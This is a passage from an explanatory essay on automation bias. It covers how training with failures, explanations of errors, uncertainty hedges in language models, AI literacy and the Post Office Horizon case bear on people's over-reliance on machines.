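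In the main session, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% didn't notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The second group had also looked at the system more often while no alarm was showing, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

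Training did not help students catch the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. About 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Both groups had checked about 60% of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% on average, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse training. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. Together, the experiments suggest that people judge each of a machine's functions separately. This is sensible, because an alarm can be faulty while the diagnosis is sound, but it means trainers have to show people each kind of failure they want them to look out for.

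The study had 23 students, so a modest effect on wrong diagnoses could have gone undetected. The result differs from the studies of government services, in which people judged other AI systems more harshly after one failed. Those people had never used the systems they were judging, whereas the students had spent hours with the aid and knew what each part did. People may generalise from a failure mainly when they know little about the machine.

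The students who had not seen the aid fail in training caught up quickly. When the aid missed a second fault, only 22% of them overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. They learned about as much from one failure on the job as the other group did from two in training, though failures in training don't hurt anyone.

Training with failures is harder when the machine rarely fails. If an aid is wrong 1% of the time, a trainee who sees 20 ordinary cases has an 82% chance of seeing no errors, so a trainer would have to add some. But a trainee who sees 2 errors in 10 cases, as in the alarm experiment, could reasonably conclude that the aid is wrong 20% of the time, and may then reject much good advice. Trainers could avoid this by showing people what an error looks like while telling them how rare errors are. Trainees might still trust the errors they remember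 over the stated rate, since students in the soldier experiments often rejected the detector even after learning that it had done better than they had.

### When an explanation excuses the machine

Another approach is to explain why a machine makes mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues found that such explanations increased students' trust and reliance in the soldier task, even when the trust was unwarranted. As with an impressive label, the extra reliance helps if the machine is better than the person and does harm if it is worse.

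Teaching people that a machine is fallible can make them rely on it more, possibly because an explanation lets them excuse the errors they see. Suppose that a detector has been right on 14 of 20 slides, or 70%. A student who is right 80% of the time should ignore it. The student then learns that shadows sometimes confuse the detector, dismisses 4 of its 6 errors as "only shadows", and leaves them out of the count. The detector now appears to have been right on 14 of 16 slides, or about 88%, and the student starts to follow it.

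The student should count an error even when its cause is known. The next set of slides will also contain shadows, so shadows can cause the same error again. The cause should affect the student's estimate only if it has gone away, for example because someone has repaired the detector.

An explanation can help, however, if it lets people recognise bad advice when they receive it. In the next example, a quarter of the slides contain confusing shadows, and the student can see which ones.

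| Who decides | Right on clear slides | Right on shadowy slides | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 80% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Detector alone | 95% | 50% | 83.75% |
| Detector on clear slides, student on shadowy ones | 95% | 70% | 88.75% |

The student does best by following the detector on some slides and ignoring it on others. To do this, they have to know about the shadows and notice them, and noticing them could be difficult when a slide appears for less than a second. If the student can't tell which slides are shadowy, the explanation can change only how much they rely on the detector overall, much like the general warning in the first table, and that change might be in the wrong direction.

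Researchers could test which of these happens by explaining the same errors to two groups and showing only one group whether the stated cause was present in each new case. They would then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. If the explanation only leads people to excuse errors, both groups should accept both kinds of advice more often. If people can use it to find errors, the group that sees whether the cause is present should accept wrong advice less often.

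### Changing the aid instead

Designers can also try to reduce over-reliance without changing what people believe, for example by having a system describe a problem and leave the decision to the user. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft in flight. One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots given wrong information did worse than with no aid, and worst with the aid that recommended actions.

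Manzey and colleagues did not find this advantage in their first experiment. Students followed the wrong diagnosis about equally often whether the aid only named the fault (43%), also listed the repairs (50%) or carried them out (36%). With 14 students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. All three aids named a specific fault, and a confident wrong diagnosis may be enough to mislead people even without a recommended action.

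Making checks easier is more promising. In the same experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took two readings to confirm, and 91.1% when they also had to test the system by intervening in it. Most of the shortfall on the hardest checks came from students whose aid carried out repairs for them. These figures fit the effort account, as does the finding that accountability can increase checking. However, easier checks would not have helped the students who opened every reading and failed to take it in.

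### Language models

Warnings about language models are usually disclaimers, such as a line under every answer saying that the model can make mistakes. A user who thought the model was infallible might learn something the first time they read it. But because the same line appears under every answer, it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Even the general message may have little effect, since people in the sham-AI experiments expected to perform better with a system they had been told was unreliable.

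A statement of uncertainty can be more useful because it can appear on some answers and not on others. Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time and writes "I'm not sure" in 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a hedged answer is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.15}{0.8 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.5$$

and the chance that an unhedged answer is right is about 89%. Out of 100 answers, 24 contain a hedge. A user who checks only these will find 12 of the 20 mistakes, whereas checking 24 answers at random would find about 5.

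If the model hedged equally often whether it was right or wrong, hedged and unhedged answers alike would have an 80% chance of being right, so the hedges would not help users tell which answers to doubt. They could even do harm if users assumed that unhedged answers were safe. In the first case, 8 of the 76 unhedged answers are still wrong, and a user who relies on the hedges will miss all of them.

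The value of expressed uncertainty therefore depends on how well the model's wording matches its accuracy. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, current models tend to give confident, fluent answers and cannot reliably express uncertainty. They cite research in which indicators of uncertainty affected over-reliance. They also describe promising technical methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, but consider the problem harder than it was for older systems that made simple predictions. Their paper is an argument about research priorities, so it does not show how much any particular indicator would help.

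People may also overlook the uncertainty they are shown. Participants in the fact-checking experiment described earlier could see the model's stated certainty beside each verdict but still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts.

Demonstrations of error show people that a machine can fail instead of just telling them. In the experiment with persuasive language models, participants reduced their reliance on the models only when they had evidence of mistakes. But a demonstration can also make people trust a machine too little. This may have happened to the people who saw an AI tool fail to draw one diagram in ten and then bid much less to use it than its record justified.

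The narrow lesson from the spacecraft experiments is a particular problem with chatbots. A control-room aid has a few functions, and a trainer can show how each one fails, but a chatbot may do tasks as different as writing code and answering medical questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this versatility can make a model seem competent at everything, which hides how uneven its abilities are. They mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A lawyer who hears about this may start to look up every case the model cites but still accept its summary of a real one.

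Systems can also add friction, such as an extra step before the user can accept an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues report that such designs influence reliance. But friction on every answer has the same weakness as a disclaimer, because it may slow people down just as much when the advice is right. It would be more useful if it appeared mainly when a mistake was likely or would be serious.

### Expertise and AI literacy

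Teaching people about AI could correct false beliefs more thoroughly than a single warning. A course in AI literacy might cover how language models produce text, why they invent facts and which tasks they do badly. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites research in which most psychologists had a limited understanding of AI tools and had learned about them mainly from the media and advertising. They would presumably benefit from such a course.

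Knowing the task well does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. Van Zyl describes a randomised trial in which physicians used an advanced language model for diagnosis and showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Doctors know better than most people what a wrong diagnosis looks like, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the only reason they would follow one. Van Zyl also cites reviews in which automation bias was more common under time pressure and affected highly experienced practitioners. A training course probably would not give a busy doctor more time to check.

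A trial of this kind shows that wrong advice can mislead trained professionals, but not whether AI-literacy teaching helps. To test that, researchers would have to assign the teaching at random and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. If all the physicians had already taken a course, their errors would show that it did not prevent every mistake, though it might still have prevented many. The trial would provide no evidence about the course if none of them had taken it.

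A good test would also measure knowledge separately from skill, because someone may pass an exam on the limits of language models and still be unable to recognise a mistake in a particular answer. The student who looked at a gas-flow reading and later misremembered it as normal had learned how the system worked and passed a test on it. Practice in reading the gauge would probably have helped that student more than further facts about the aid.

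People also need to keep the skill to check a machine's output, which correcting their beliefs about the machine would not restore. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who used AI to find abnormalities during colonoscopies. Before using it extensively, they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28% of unassisted examinations. Afterward, they detected them in 22%. The drop could reflect other changes, such as a different mix of patients. But if the AI was the cause, doctors could become less able to notice its mistakes even as they came to understand its limits.

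### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Institutions can treat computers as reliable whatever their members believe. In 1999 the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

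A rule of evidence helped the prosecutions. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to find some evidence of a fault, although the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that might have contained it.

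This presumption resembles belief in machine infallibility, but it only settles who has to produce evidence first. A judge can apply it while privately thinking that computers often go wrong, just as a judge can presume that a defendant is innocent while suspecting otherwise. Evidence can also overturn the presumption, at least in principle, whereas a person who is certain that a machine is perfect has no reason to look for evidence of errors.

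Not everyone who acted on figures from the Post Office's Horizon system believed them. The public inquiry into the scandal reported in 2025 that some employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, while the organisation continued to say its data was accurate. Training those employees about software errors would have taught them little. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when an institution has reasons to defend a machine, and the people it accuses cannot check that machine, than of how much people trust computers.

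The rule and the belief would also need different corrections. If prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working, jurors might still give its records too much weight. A defendant without access to the error logs would struggle to show what had gone wrong even if jurors learned to doubt computers.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. Requiring full proof of reliability for every computer record would have a similar drawback to a general warning. It would keep out some faulty evidence, but it would also make sound evidence from phones, cameras and breathalysers harder to use. Requiring the owner of a disputed system to disclose its known faults would be more selective, because it would help courts tell which records were wrong.
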